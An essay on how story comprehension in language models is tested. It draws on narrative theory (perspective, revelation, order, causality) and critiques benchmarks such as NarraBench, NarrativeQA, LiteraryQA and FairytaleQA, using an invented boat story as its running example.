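# Testing story comprehension in language models: perspective, revelation and causal structure

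## What is there to understand in a story besides what happens?

Story comprehension is the ability to work out what happened in a story, to whom and why, and to follow how the narrator tells it. Psychologists were testing it in human readers by the 1970s, and computer scientists now test it in language models, the programs behind chatbots. Testers usually provide a story and ask questions about it or request a summary. Most of the questions are about events, and a reader can answer them all correctly but still miss how the story is told. For example, someone who can list the events of a detective novel may not have noticed that the author withheld the murderer's name until the last chapter, or that the narrator was covering for him.

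A short invented story will serve as an example.

> On Monday morning Mara walked down to the harbour and found her family's boat gone from its mooring. At the next mooring the neighbour, who had always envied them the boat, was mending a net and would not meet her eye. She called him a thief in front of the whole quay. He denied it, and before the month was out he had left the village. In November Mara found a receipt in the torn lining of her brother's coat. He had sold the boat on the Sunday, the day before she found it gone, and hidden the receipt from her.

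The main events happen in this order: (1) the brother sells the boat; (2) he hides the receipt; (3) Mara finds the mooring empty; (4) she accuses the neighbour; (5) the neighbour leaves the village; (6) Mara finds the receipt. The text starts at event 3 and reaches events 1 and 2 only in its last sentence.

### Story, discourse and the act of telling

The Russian formalists, a group of literary critics active in the 1920s, had separate words for the events of a narrative and for their telling. Viktor Shklovsky, writing about Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy*, called the events the *fabula* and their artistic shaping the *sujet*. In a 1925 textbook, Boris Tomashevsky wrote that the fabula is what really happened, and the sujet is "how the reader has learnt about it". *Narrative Constitution*, an entry in the *Living Handbook of Narratology*, describes how Tzvetan Todorov renamed the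 pair *histoire* and *discours* in 1966, and how they became *story* and *discourse* in English. Story means the events as they happened in the world of the narrative. Discourse means the telling: which events the author selects, how the author arranges them, and how much room each one gets.

Writers use these terms inconsistently. The novelist E. M. Forster used "story" for events arranged only by time and "plot" for events also linked by cause. In *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026) went back to "fabula" because computational researchers often use "story" and "narrative" interchangeably.

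In *Narrative Discourse* (1972, English translation 1980), the French theorist Genette added the act of telling as a third item. In Books IX to XII of the *Odyssey*, Ulysses recounts his adventures to the Phaeacians. In Genette's terms, the adventures are the story, the speech is the narrative, and the act of recounting, which is as much a deed of Ulysses's as killing his wife's suitors, is the narrating. The separation matters most if Ulysses is lying, because then the adventures exist only through his telling of them. A reader of fiction, whether human or machine, has only the text and must infer both the events and the narrator's situation from it.

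Genette sorted the relations among these levels under three headings from the grammar of verbs. *Tense* covers the relations in time between the events and their telling: order, duration and frequency. *Mood* covers how fully, and from what point of view, the text represents the events. *Voice* covers the narrator, the audience and the situation of telling. Genette deliberately separated point of view from voice, but *Using Large Language Models for Understanding Narrative Discourse* (Piper and Bagga, 2024) puts it under voice, as does *NARRABENCH* (Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper, 2025), a survey and classification of narrative tests.

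### Perspective

He wanted to separate the question "who speaks?" from the question "who sees?". In the boat story, an unnamed narrator speaks and Mara sees. In *Perspective*, Niederhoff (2011) defines perspective as the way a narrator's or character's position, personality and values influence the representation of the story. A boy can say that his father "towered above me" even if his father isn't tall. Similarly, the narrator states the neighbour's envy as a fact, but it is Mara's interpretation. Once the receipt turns up, it seems much more likely that the neighbour didn't meet her eye because he was busy with a net.

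Focalization, the narrower term, refers to the perception or mind through which the narrator filters a passage. Genette distinguished its types by comparing what the narrator tells with what a character knows. In zero focalization, the narrator tells more than any character knows. In internal focalization, the narrator tells only what a given character knows. In external focalization, the narrator tells less than the character knows, reporting only what a camera could record. The boat story is internal, since the narrator mentions the sale only when Mara learns of it. With zero focalization, it could have opened with the brother counting his money. An external version would describe the shouting on the quay but not what Mara suspected.

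A passage can stay within what a character knows without being told from her point of view, though. The handbook's companion entry, *Focalization*, recounts an objection from the critic Andreas Kablitz. A novel might open by stating who a woman is, whom she married and how long she has lived in a certain town. The opening reveals nothing she does not know, yet nobody would describe it as told from her point of view. So testing whether a model can track what a character knows does not test whether it can identify the point of view.

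### Order and cause

Narration order is the order in which the text mentions events, and chronological order is the order in which they happened. Genette called any mismatch between them an *anachrony*. A return to an earlier event is an *analepsis*, roughly a flashback, and an early mention of a later event is a *prolepsis*. His notation uses letters for position in the text and numbers for position in chronological order. The *Iliad* opens with the wrath of Achilles, then names the sufferings it brought on the Greeks, then the quarrel that caused the wrath, the plague that caused the quarrel, and the insult to a priest that caused the plague. Genette wrote this as A4-B5-C3-D2-E1. In the same notation, the boat story is A3-B4-C5-D6-E1-F2.

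Readers can restore the chronology of the boat story by using the time marker ("the day before") or by reasoning that the boat had to go before the mooring could be empty. A correct answer about order may therefore depend more on common sense about boats than on attention to the text. At the other extreme, in novels such as Alain Robbe-Grillet's, the author has deliberately disrupted the time references and there is no chronology to recover.

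Events in a story can be linked by cause as well as by sequence. In Forster's standard example, "The king died and then the queen died" reports a sequence, and adding "of grief" supplies a cause. The causal structure of a story is the network of such links. In the boat story, the sale emptied the mooring, the empty mooring led Mara to accuse the neighbour, and most readers will assume that the accusation drove him out. The narrator never says so; only an "and" connects his denial with his departure. Hiding the receipt produced no quarrel by itself, but it kept Mara from learning the truth in time. The last event, her finding the receipt, follows the neighbour's departure but does not result from it. Piper, in *Computational Narrative Understanding* (2023), described the role of causality in narrative change as relatively underexplored in computational work.

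### Suspense, curiosity and surprise

Revelation is the schedule on which an author withholds and releases information. *Stories Are to Entertain* (Brewer and Lichtenstein, 1982) gives the best-known account of it. Psychologists had mostly studied stories by testing how well people remembered them. Brewer and Lichtenstein found the same patterns of recall when they showed people videotapes of ordinary activities, such as setting up a slide projector, instead of stories. People remembered goal-directed actions better than other actions, and they tended to recall an out-of-place action in its usual position. Brewer and Lichtenstein concluded that the earlier experiments had largely measured how people understand plans. They also pointed out that if stories were judged by ease of comprehension, every mystery would count as badly organised, because its author scatters the early events and holds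 back at least one crucial fact until near the end.

Their own theory links how a text arranges events to what the reader feels. They illustrated three arrangements with one episode, in which a sniper shoots a man named Charles at his window.

To create *suspense*, the author puts an event that could have serious consequences early in the text and delays the outcome. The reader learns that a sniper is waiting outside and then follows Charles as he gets up and walks to the window. The reader feels suspense even though Charles suspects nothing. To create *curiosity*, the author omits a significant early event but supplies enough for the reader to notice the gap. Charles falls dead, and the police find broken glass. To create *surprise*, the author omits such an event without any sign that it is missing. Charles walks to the window, the glass breaks, he falls, and then a shot echoes in the distance.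 Curiosity and surprise can thus involve the same omission, but they differ in whether the reader knows that something is missing.

Reader ratings support the theory fairly well. In a 1981 experiment, Brewer and Lichtenstein had readers rate versions of a story about a district attorney who drives home with a time bomb in his car. The web page *Brewer & Lichtenstein (1981)* (2007) reproduces the mean scores. The suspense version, which opens with the bomb, scored 4.85 for liking. A surprise version that mentions the bomb only after it explodes scored 4.30, and a version that gives away the outcome on the first page scored 3.65. The events are the same in all three, so the arrangement must account for the differences. A version with no bomb scored 2.15, but that result is less informative because the events changed too.

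One text can combine several arrangements. In *Story Structure and Reader Affect in American and Hungarian Short Stories*, Brewer and Ohtsuka (1986) had 48 students each read two of twelve published stories and rate them section by section. In Shirley Jackson's "The Lottery", curiosity about what would happen next reached 6.3 out of 7 just before the end, and surprise peaked at 5.1 in the final section, where the reader discovers that the townspeople will stone the winner to death. But a reader's feelings are an imperfect guide to structure. A Ray Bradbury story about Martians had the highest average surprise, which Brewer and Ohtsuka attributed to the unexpected information its strange setting kept producing, rather than to any withheld fact.

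The boat story also mixes curiosity and surprise. The reader is curious from the first sentence because the story does not explain how the boat left its mooring. A reader who accepts Mara's accusation as the answer stops looking for another, does not suspect that the narrator has left out anything about the brother, and is surprised by the receipt. A reader who doubts Mara stays curious to the end. The effect of revelation here therefore depends on perspective, specifically on how far the reader trusts Mara's view of the neighbour. The author could turn the same six events into suspense by starting with the sale on Sunday and letting the reader watch Mara walk towards the wrong man.

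### What a summary leaves out

Each of the four abilities suggests a question about the boat story.

| Ability | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Whose knowledge limits what the narrator reports? | Mara's |
| Revelation | When does the reader learn that the brother sold the boat? | At the very end, after the neighbour has gone |
| Order | Which came first, the sale or the accusation? | The sale |
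| Causal structure | Why did the neighbour leave? | Because Mara publicly accused him |

A plot summary might read: *Mara's brother sold the family boat and hid the receipt. Mara found the mooring empty and accused a neighbour. The neighbour left the village, and Mara later found the receipt.* Every statement in it is true, and it answers the question about order. But the reader has to guess why the neighbour left, as with Forster's king and queen. The summary also doesn't answer the questions about perspective and revelation, because an author could tell the same six events from the brother's side, starting with the sale. The summary would still be correct, but the answers in the first two rows of the table would change. A reader could work out those answers only if the summary also described how the story was told.

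### How a test turns answers into scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Each task usually has a reference answer, called the gold answer. Accuracy is the share of tasks on which the model's answer matches the gold answer.

Accuracy can flatter a model when one answer is much commoner than the others. Suppose a benchmark has 100 pairs of events and asks whether each pair happened in the order in which the text mentions it. For 90 pairs the gold answer is "yes", and for the 10 that involve a flashback it is "no". A model that always answers "yes" has an accuracy of 90% and has not understood one flashback. The F1 score guards against this by looking at each answer category separately. It combines precision (P), the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, with recall (R), the share of the true "yes" cases that the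 model finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For "yes", precision is 0.90 and recall is 1, so F1 is about 0.95. For "no", F1 is 0 because the model never identifies a "no" case. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average over the categories, here about 0.47. Some researchers instead weight each category by its frequency, which would raise this useless model's score to 0.85.

These scores are only as reliable as the gold answers behind them, and people often disagree on questions about how a story is told. Piper and Bagga had three trained student coders rate passages for features such as conflict, dialogue and events told out of order, on a scale from 0 (not present) to 2 (strongly present). All three gave the same rating only 43% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a weighted F1 of 0.79 when the majority's rating was the gold answer, and 0.95 when a match with any one coder was enough. The looser rule is generous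 because it can accept several different ratings for the same passage, but the stricter rule marks the model wrong for giving the same rating as a trained coder whom the other two outvoted.

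## How much of story comprehension do existing benchmarks cover?

Hamilton and colleagues compiled NarraBench, a list of fifty things a reader might understand about a narrative, and looked for benchmarks that test each one. They estimate that existing benchmarks cover 27% of the list well. This figure is uncertain because it seems to rely on generous scoring and on several benchmarks that contain no stories, and the survey omits some well-known story datasets. The gaps the survey reports in coverage of perspective and revelation are better supported.

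### Fifty tasks and three labels

The list has four dimensions. Three of them, story, discourse and narration, follow Genette. The fourth, situatedness, comes from the narratologist David Herman and covers the circumstances in which somebody tells a narrative. The dimensions divide into twelve features. Story has six: characters, their social network, events, plot, structure and setting. Discourse has time and revelation, and narration has perspective and style. Situatedness has the author's motivation and paratext, meaning facts about a text such as its genre, author and date. The features break down into fifty tasks, each with a sample question, and 28 of the tasks belong to story.

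Every task carries three labels that describe the kind of answer it calls for:

- *Scale* is local if the question concerns one point in the text, and global if it concerns the whole.
- *Mode* is discrete for a single value, progressive for a series of values that follows the text along, and holistic for an overall answer in ordinary prose.
- *Variance* is deterministic if there is one right answer, consensus if answers cluster around a clear favourite, and perspectival if they legitimately differ from reader to reader.

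In the boat story, "Who sees the neighbour avoid Mara's eye?" is a local, discrete and deterministic question, and the answer is Mara. Suspense is global, progressive and perspectival, so a model would have to rate it as the story went along, and two sensible readers could rate it differently.

Nine of the fifty tasks bear directly on perspective, revelation, order and causal structure.

| Ability | Sample question | Expected answers | Benchmarks listed |
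|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective (point of view) | Who is telling? | One right answer | None |
| Perspective (focalization) | From whose POV are we seeing events? | One right answer | None |
| Perspective (dialogue) | Who speaks? | One right answer | 2 |
| Revelation (suspense) | Is key information being withheld? | Open to interpretation | 1 |
| Revelation (curiosity) | Are causal antecedents being withheld? | Open to interpretation | None |
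| Revelation (surprise) | Is key information suddenly revealed? | Open to interpretation | None |
| Order | Does this scene come before or after? | One right answer | None |
| Order | Does this story tell events out of order? | One right answer | 4 |
| Causal structure | What caused this event? | Open to interpretation | None |

The sample question for suspense, "Is key information being withheld?", is poor. Brewer and Lichtenstein associate withholding an early event with curiosity and surprise, so a benchmark built on this question would not reliably distinguish suspense from curiosity.

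### How the survey rated each benchmark

To qualify, a benchmark needed public code and data, a ready-made way to run any language model on it, and scores that can be compared between models. Hamilton and colleagues found 78 candidates, but 39 had no data available, in some cases because the texts were under copyright and in others because the links were dead.

The survey assigns each of the other 39 benchmarks to a task and counts how many of the benchmark's three labels differ from the task's, which it calls the edit distance. Ten benchmarks have a distance of 0 ("good"), 14 a distance of 1 ("decent") and ten a distance of 2 ("poor"). The survey ignores the five that differ on all three labels, which leaves 34.

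The edit distance compares only the form of the answers. Whether a benchmark has the same subject as the task was judged separately, and in some cases loosely.

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that benchmark designers overemphasise story. They count 19 benchmarks on story, two on narration, five on discourse and five on situatedness. Those figures add up to 31, but the survey's full results list 34, with 22 on story. On either count, story has a little over 60% of the benchmarks, but it also has 56% of the tasks in the survey's list, so much of the imbalance comes from the list itself. Discourse has five benchmarks for eight tasks, nearly as many per task as story, although four of the five concern order. The real shortage is in narration, which has only two benchmarks, both filed under dialogue, for eight tasks.

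### Where the 27% comes from

The survey gives no formula for its headline figure, and coverage can be calculated from its results in several ways. Ten benchmarks fit a task exactly, but four of them are on order, so the ten cover only seven of the fifty tasks, or 14%. Counting the seven tasks that have a benchmark one label off raises the share to 28%, and counting the five more that have one two labels off raises it to 38%.

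Partial credit gives the closest match. If an exact fit earns one point, a fit with one wrong label two-thirds of a point, and a fit with two wrong labels one-third, the result is

(7 × 1 + 7 × 2/3 + 5 × 1/3) / 50 = 13.3 / 50 ≈ 26.7%.

If Hamilton and colleagues did calculate it this way, the phrase "well captured" in their abstract is too strong, because nearly half of the 13.3 points come from tasks for which the survey found no benchmark that fits exactly.

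The survey's counts of exact fits also disagree. According to the introduction, 32 of the 39 available benchmarks fail to align exactly with narrative theory, which leaves seven that do, but the tally of distances lists ten. The most likely explanation is that seven is the number of tasks covered and ten is the number of benchmarks covering them. Hamilton and colleagues published a version in March 2026 at EACL, the European computational linguistics conference, and its abstract still gives the figures of 78 benchmarks and 27%.

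Any such percentage also gives the fifty tasks equal weight, so knowing which platform published a text counts as much as knowing what caused an event. Hamilton and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated this weighting, and that the list rests on the assumption that abilities such as perspective and revelation can be tested in isolation.

### Benchmarks without stories

The only benchmark listed under revelation is *ConflictBank* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which the survey files under suspense. It tests how a model responds when a document contradicts what the model learned in training. Su and colleagues took 2.9 million factual claims from the database Wikidata and replaced one item in each, so that Elon Musk, for example, becomes the head of Google. They had a language model write supporting evidence in the style of an encyclopaedia, a book or a news report. Then they measured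 how often various models gave the original answer and how often they gave the false one. The benchmark contains no story, so it can't test how withholding information creates suspense for a reader. The survey rates the fit as poor, but *ConflictBank* still earns a third of a point under partial credit.

Judging by their titles in the survey's bibliography, four other entries are about as far from storytelling as *ConflictBank*. The setting benchmark tests whether models can tell where a photograph was taken. The two authorship benchmarks concern citations in scientific papers and writers on the dark web, and the date benchmark concerns recall of facts over time. Dropping these four and *ConflictBank* removes three points from the partial-credit total and lowers coverage to about 21%.

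The entries on order and plot do at least deal with events. For *MAVEN-ERE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) had annotators place the events of 4,480 Wikipedia articles on timelines, then derived 1.2 million temporal relations from them. The survey counts this as an exact fit for order, with labels that match the question of whether a story tells events out of order. But a timeline gives only the chronological order, and to answer that question a model would also have to compare it with the order in which the text mentions the events.

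*MAVEN-ERE* also contains 57,992 causal relations, yet the survey lists it only under order and leaves the row for event causality empty. *The Event StoryLine Corpus* (Caselli and Vossen, 2017) fits that row even better. It marks pairs of events in 258 news articles where one event explains why the other happened, as an earthquake explains why people were trapped. The survey lists it under plot arc, the overall shape of a story. So the survey's own list did include tests of causal structure, though their texts are encyclopaedia entries and news reports of disasters and crimes.

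### Story datasets missing from the list

Some tests of cause do use stories. *Are NLP Models Good at Tracing Thoughts*, an earlier survey by Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), describes several datasets that are absent from NarraBench's results. TellMeWhy contains why-questions about short narratives, and GLUCOSE contains explanations of implicit causes and effects in children's stories. Others include NarrativeQA, which has questions about whole books and film scripts, and FairytaleQA, whose questions cover seven kinds of narrative element. StoryCommonsense covers characters' motives and emotions, and in the Story Cloze Test a model picks the more plausible ending for a very short story.

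The survey's requirement for ready-made code may explain some of these absences. Hamilton and colleagues report finding many annotated datasets about events, but none equipped to serve as a benchmark. The empty row for causality therefore shows only that nothing met the survey's conditions, and researchers may still have tested the ability. Requiring ready-made code is reasonable for anyone who wants to run tests immediately, but it is too strict for measuring what researchers have studied. It is especially likely to exclude work on modern fiction, because copyright often prevents researchers from releasing the texts.

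However, it can hardly account for all of them. In October 2026, *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* still used XStoryCloze, a descendant of the Story Cloze Test, as one of six benchmarks for measuring how damage to a model's internal representations of narrative affects its performance. A dataset that other researchers use as a standard benchmark should have qualified.

Adding the six missing datasets would raise coverage of story, especially causality. It would do little for the other gaps, since none of the six, as Zhu and colleagues describe them, is designed to test point of view, focalization or withheld information. Liu and colleagues surveyed 68 papers that apply narrative theory to language models and likewise found narration "almost never addressed". Their finding only partly supports this conclusion, because they count focalization as part of discourse rather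 than narration.

### Which questions have one right answer?

The variance labels directly affect the coverage figure. The survey classifies causality as open to interpretation, so a benchmark with a single gold answer for each causal question would lose a point of fit. A benchmark that accepted several answers about focalization would also lose a point, because the survey classifies focalization as having one correct answer.

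Human readers agree only moderately about focalization. For *Says Who?* (2024), Hicke, Feldkamp and colleagues had three annotators label each of 256 paragraphs from Stephen King novels as internal, external or zero focalization, without discussing them first. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.55 in the first round and 0.65 in the second. In one difficult passage, a girl called Trisha "could see" fresh marks on a fallen tree, which an outside observer could have seen too. After discussion, the annotators agreed to label a passage internal if it contained a word such as "saw" or "heard".

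Hicke and colleagues eventually had an agreed label for every paragraph, and they took this as a sign that correct labels existed. But the annotators could also have reached agreement by adopting a convention that determined the labels. In the second round, an outside adjudicator decided the disputed cases, which produces a single label even if no single label is correct. NarraBench's question may be easier, since it is about whose point of view the reader gets rather than which of Genette's types applies. Most readers of the boat story would say "Mara" even if they disagreed about the type.

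More recent work treats focalization less rigidly. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) has models rate it from 1 to 5, according to how central one character's or narrator's perspective is to a passage. *FocalLens* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring narrative perspective, allows a passage to have several labels at once, for focalization through a character's perceptions, psychology or ideology. Two annotators independently labeled 100 paragraphs, and their sets of labels had an average overlap of 0.94, where 1 means identical sets. This score is not corrected for chance agreement, so it cannot be compared directly with the alphas from the King novels. It does suggest that readers can label focalization consistently without having to choose a single category.

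The label for causality is doubtful in the opposite direction. NarraBench labels order as deterministic and causality as perspectival, so one would expect annotators to agree clearly more about time than about cause. Wang and colleagues' annotators agreed slightly more about cause, with kappa scores (another measure that corrects for chance) of 0.695 for cause and 0.678 for time. The comparison is rough, because they judged causes only for pairs of events already placed in order or found to overlap. In Caselli and Vossen's corpus, agreement on which events explain one another ranged from 0.48 for reports of a prison escape to 0.72 for reports of a shooting. A single variance label for all causal questions hides the fact that some are more open than others. Everyone who finishes the boat story knows why the mooring was empty, but they have to infer why the neighbour left.

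### Which gaps have closed?

The focalization row was incomplete from the start because it omitted a 2024 study in which Hicke and colleagues tested 17 models and simpler baselines on the task. *FocalLens* has since added 300 labelled paragraphs from four works, including *Persuasion* and *Ulysses*, to help its makers choose a model for their tool. Both collections are small, but they show that the task can be scored.

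Two papers from 2025 also address revelation but are missing from NarraBench's results. One compares models' judgements of suspense with those of human readers, and the other proposes a framework for evaluating surprise. *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026), a paper on story generation, cites both.

*LitVISTA* (2026), a larger benchmark that appeared in July, tests whether models can locate the important events in a literary text and work out their function and place in the whole. This is closer to discourse than most of the survey's entries. Models from the GPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini families had trouble combining function with structure even when told where the events were. When they had to find the events themselves, they failed mostly by picking the wrong ones or misplacing them in the text.

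## What do question-answering and summarisation tests ask about stories?

NarraBench omits some of the most widely used tests of story comprehension. Most of the questions in these tests are about who did what, where and why. Few are about how the author tells the story, and a model can answer many of the "why" questions by finding the right sentence. Several of the tests use famous books that were probably in the models' training data, so the scores may partly reflect memory. Tests that ask for a summary mainly check whether it is accurate and easy to follow, and a summary can be both without preserving the story's viewpoint, flashbacks or surprises.

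### Questions written from plot summaries

*The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge* (Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) introduced NarrativeQA, a dataset of 46,765 questions designed to stop programs from answering by matching words. The questions cover 1,567 stories, about half of them books from the free online library Project Gutenberg and the rest film scripts, each paired with a plot summary from Wikipedia. Paid online workers read only the summary, then wrote questions in their own words, as if for students who had read the full story, and supplied short answers. A model can attempt the questions from the summary or, in the harder version, from the full text.

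Someone who writes a question while looking at a passage tends to reuse its words, which makes the passage easy to find. The workers couldn't do this with the full texts because they saw only summaries, but this also limited their questions to what the summaries included.

One question is what year Rogers, the hero of *Armageddon 2419 A.D.*, woke from a sleep of almost five centuries. Rogers narrates the book and explains that he lived 29 years before his sleep and has lived another 52 "since 2419". The reader has to infer the year he woke from this, so the question does test the order of events. But the summary is in the third person and gives the year directly. A worker who had read only the summary could not have known that Rogers is the narrator, and so could not have asked about it.

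Another question is which fatal injury leads to Jacob's death in the film *Jacob's Ladder*, and the answer is a bayonet wound in the stomach. Jacob is stabbed early in the script, but the doctors pronounce him dead only at the end. Kočiský and colleagues use the question to show how far apart the relevant passages can be, and answering it does require connecting a cause with a distant effect. However, the question already includes the fact that the wound was fatal, which the script doesn't reveal until the end. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the model recognised this delay in the script.

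In a sample of 300 NarrativeQA questions, 31% were about a person, 10% about a place and 9% about the reason for something, while 25% called for a description. Roughly 15% were about something connected with an event, such as what happened before or after it. NarrativeQA therefore includes questions about order and cause, but it has no category for perspective or revelation. Workers were also told not to ask about the author.

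Some evaluations, including *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models, use only the easier version of NarrativeQA, which gives models summaries instead of the full stories. Kočiský and colleagues found that 44% of the gold answers appear word for word in the summaries, compared with 30% in the full texts. On this version, a model can score well without reading any narrative longer than a Wikipedia plot section.

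### Marking answers in free wording

Kočiský and colleagues scored each model answer by how closely its wording matched either of two gold answers. One of their measures, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in the model's answer and a gold answer, with or without gaps. Precision is the length of this sequence divided by the length of the model's answer, and recall is its length divided by the length of the gold answer. ROUGE-L combines precision and recall in the same way as F1.

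Scoring answers by word overlap works badly for questions about stories. Suppose the question is why the neighbour left the village, and the gold answer is "Because Mara publicly accused him". The answer "He could not live down being called a thief" is acceptable, but it shares no words with the gold answer and scores 0. "Because Mara publicly thanked him" is wrong, but it shares four words out of five and scores 0.8.

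Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli (2025), in *LiteraryQA*, checked how much this matters. They first cleaned up NarrativeQA's test set. Of its 177 books, eight had the wrong summary, 20 were plays and 11 were not narratives. Removing these and all the film scripts left 138 books. They then used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, to find and correct faulty questions and answers. One question, for example, was why a new ship came from Liverpool, although in the summary it was a new crew. The cleaned test set, LiteraryQA, has 3,785 questions, down from 10,557.

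Two of the researchers then rated seven models' answers to 500 of these questions on a scale from 1 to 5. They compared the ranking of the models by these ratings with the rankings by automatic scores, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. ROUGE-L had a tau of only 0.06, which means it put about 11 of the 21 possible pairs of models in the same order as the human ratings, hardly better than chance. METEOR, which also counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches, reached 0.44. Prometheus 2, a small language model trained to grade answers, had the highest tau, 0.69, when given the plot summary. With only seven models these figures are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for Prometheus 2 runs from 0.33 to 0.98.

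The choice of score can reverse how two models rank. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the second-lowest ROUGE-L score of the seven models and the highest rating from Prometheus 2. NExtLong, an open model, had the highest ROUGE-L score and the lowest rating. Older NarrativeQA scores based on shared wording are therefore a poor guide to which model understood more.

A grader with the plot summary can recognise a correct answer that is worded unexpectedly, but it has little basis for judging a remark about how the author told the story. *LitSeg* (2026), a paper on dividing literary texts into passages for retrieval, describes a related problem with automatic scores, which penalise answers for adding relevant details that the gold answer lacks. For this reason, the paper also includes human comparisons of the answers.

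Recent LiteraryQA scores are much higher than the early NarrativeQA ones, but they use a different scale. In *Storyline Trees*, Ou and Lapata (2026) tested two models from the open Qwen3 family, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader. The larger model answered 60% of the questions correctly when given as much of the book as would fit, and 69% when it could use an outline of the storylines to decide which scenes to look up. Qwen3 is not a frontier model, so these figures are weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 can do.

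### Seven kinds of question about fairy tales

FairytaleQA is better suited to comparing abilities because every question has a label for what it asks about. The seven labels come from earlier research on how children understand stories. *Fantastic Questions and Where to Find Them* (Xu, Ritchie and colleagues, 2022) presents the dataset, which covers 278 fairy tales from Project Gutenberg. Five annotators with degrees in education, psychology or cognitive science read the full tales and wrote 10,580 questions for children up to about age 14.

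The table paraphrases one question of each type and gives test-set ROUGE-L scores for BART, a language model that Xu and colleagues trained on the dataset, and for human annotators. The human score compares one annotator's answer with another's.

| Type | Share of questions | Sample question and answer | BART | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 31.6% | What did the cook do after opening the hamper? Unpacked the vegetables | 0.61 | 0.71 |
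| Causal relationship | 27.8% | Why did the two mice tumble in, squeaking? The cat was chasing them | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Character | 11.1% | Who looked after the siblings once their mother had died? Their stepmother | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Feeling | 9.7% | How did the princess feel in her new home? Happy | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Outcome | 9.3% | What happened to Timmy once he was in the hamper? It took him to the garden | 0.49 | 0.57 |
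| Setting | 6.0% | Where did the family live? Near the forest | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Prediction | 4.6% | How will the other animals treat the duckling? They will look down on it | 0.30 | 0.37 |

BART is long out of date, but its results show how easily scores by question type can mislead. It scored far lower on causal questions than on character questions, but so did humans, because two people are more likely to use the same words for a character, such as "their stepmother", than for a reason. Dividing BART's score by the human score gives a fairer comparison. By that measure, BART was weakest on questions about what leads to what. It reached 73% of the human score on causal questions, 82% on predictions and 85% on outcomes, compared with at least 86% on every other type. The same three types came last on a second set of held-out questions, in a different order.

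Causal and outcome questions together make up 37% of FairytaleQA, so it covers cause far more fully than NarrativeQA does. Many outcome questions also test order, since they ask what happened after something else. Only the questions about feelings involve perspective, and even these may not require the reader to imagine anyone's state of mind. BART scored higher than people on the feelings questions in the second set. Xu and colleagues explain that the tales usually state feelings outright, so the task was to find the right words.

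The prediction questions come closest to testing an understanding of revelation. In one tale, a foreign doctor arrives at court and asks to see the king's daughter alone, and readers must predict who he will turn out to be. He is the lad who gave her the apples that made her grow horns. A reader who answers before the tale reveals this has noticed that his identity is missing and inferred it. A model given the whole tale can find the answer later in the text, so the question can test anticipation only if the text stops before the reveal.

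Xu and colleagues also tried 11 questions about one story on 120 children in kindergarten or just below that age. The children's scores correlated at 0.76 with their scores on an established vocabulary test. The questions had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.83, which means that children who did well on some tended to do well on the others. This is good evidence that the questions measure something consistently, but it is not evidence that the seven types measure different skills.

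FairytaleQA is still in use. *Narrative Knowledge Weaver* (2026), a paper on helping models retrieve information from long stories, used it alongside questions on film scripts. A language model judged whether each answer matched the reference answer in meaning.

### Answering "why" without following the story

About three-quarters of FairytaleQA's questions are explicit, meaning that the annotator took the answer directly from the text. A "causal" label is therefore much weaker evidence that a question tests causal reasoning. The question about the mice comes from Beatrix Potter's *The Tale of Johnny Town-Mouse*, where the narrator reports in a single sentence that the mice came tumbling in and that the visiting country mouse learned with horror that the cat was chasing them. A model can find the words "tumbling in" and copy the end of the sentence without knowing why a cat might make mice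 run. The gold answer also leaves out the visitor's horror, although his view of the scene makes the sentence funny.

The boat story could allow the same shortcut. If it had included the sentence "He left the village because Mara had called him a thief", a model could answer "Why did the neighbour leave?" just by searching for "left" and "because". Both versions have the same causal structure and could have the same question and gold answer, but only the actual story requires the reader to infer why he left.

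A misleading "because" would make the question harder. If the narrator had written "The boat was gone because the neighbour had taken it; she was sure of that", a model that relied on the nearest "because" would answer that the neighbour took it. To reach the right answer, the brother, a reader would have to recognise that the sentence gives Mara's opinion and remember the receipt. The question would still be labelled "causal", but answering it would also depend on perspective and revelation.

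BART did worse when the story didn't state the answer, scoring 0.62 on the test set's explicit questions and 0.29 on its implicit ones. Human scores also fell, from 0.75 to 0.33, so much of the drop probably comes from implicit answers having more acceptable wordings rather than from harder reasoning.

Longer texts do not remove the shortcut. *L-Eval* (2023), a collection of tests for models that can read long documents, includes 202 questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice set based on stories of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). *L-Eval* reports that a model could solve most QuALITY questions by extracting the right paragraphs. One of these questions asks why a character named Syme accepted a mission, and the correct option is that he expected a reward. To make models use the whole text, *L-Eval* adds questions such as who speaks the longest piece of dialogue and how many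 sentences the story contains. Answering those requires the whole text, but someone could do it without understanding the story.

### Whole novels and the problem of counting

NovelQA contains questions on 89 English novels, about a quarter of them in copyright. According to Bonomo and colleagues, the novels out of copyright average 179,000 tokens, roughly two and a half times as long as the books in LiteraryQA. Some of NovelQA's questions follow templates and others were written freely, and each answer comes with the paragraphs that support it. Models can choose from given options or answer in their own words.

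Each NovelQA question has one label for its complexity and another for its subject. The complexity labels are "single-hop" for questions that depend on one piece of evidence, "multi-hop" for those that require the model to combine several, and "detail" for those about small particulars. Ou and Lapata report results by label for the smaller of their Qwen3 models, which worked with the outline of storylines. They hid the answer options so that the model couldn't choose by elimination.

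| Label | Share of questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 42.7% | 66.3% |
| Multi-hop | 35.0% | 30.5% |
| Detail | 22.2% | 59.2% |
| Plot | 25.6% | 67.3% |
| Setting | 11.4% | 66.5% |
| Character | 18.3% | 62.2% |
| Meaning | 15.9% | 54.1% |
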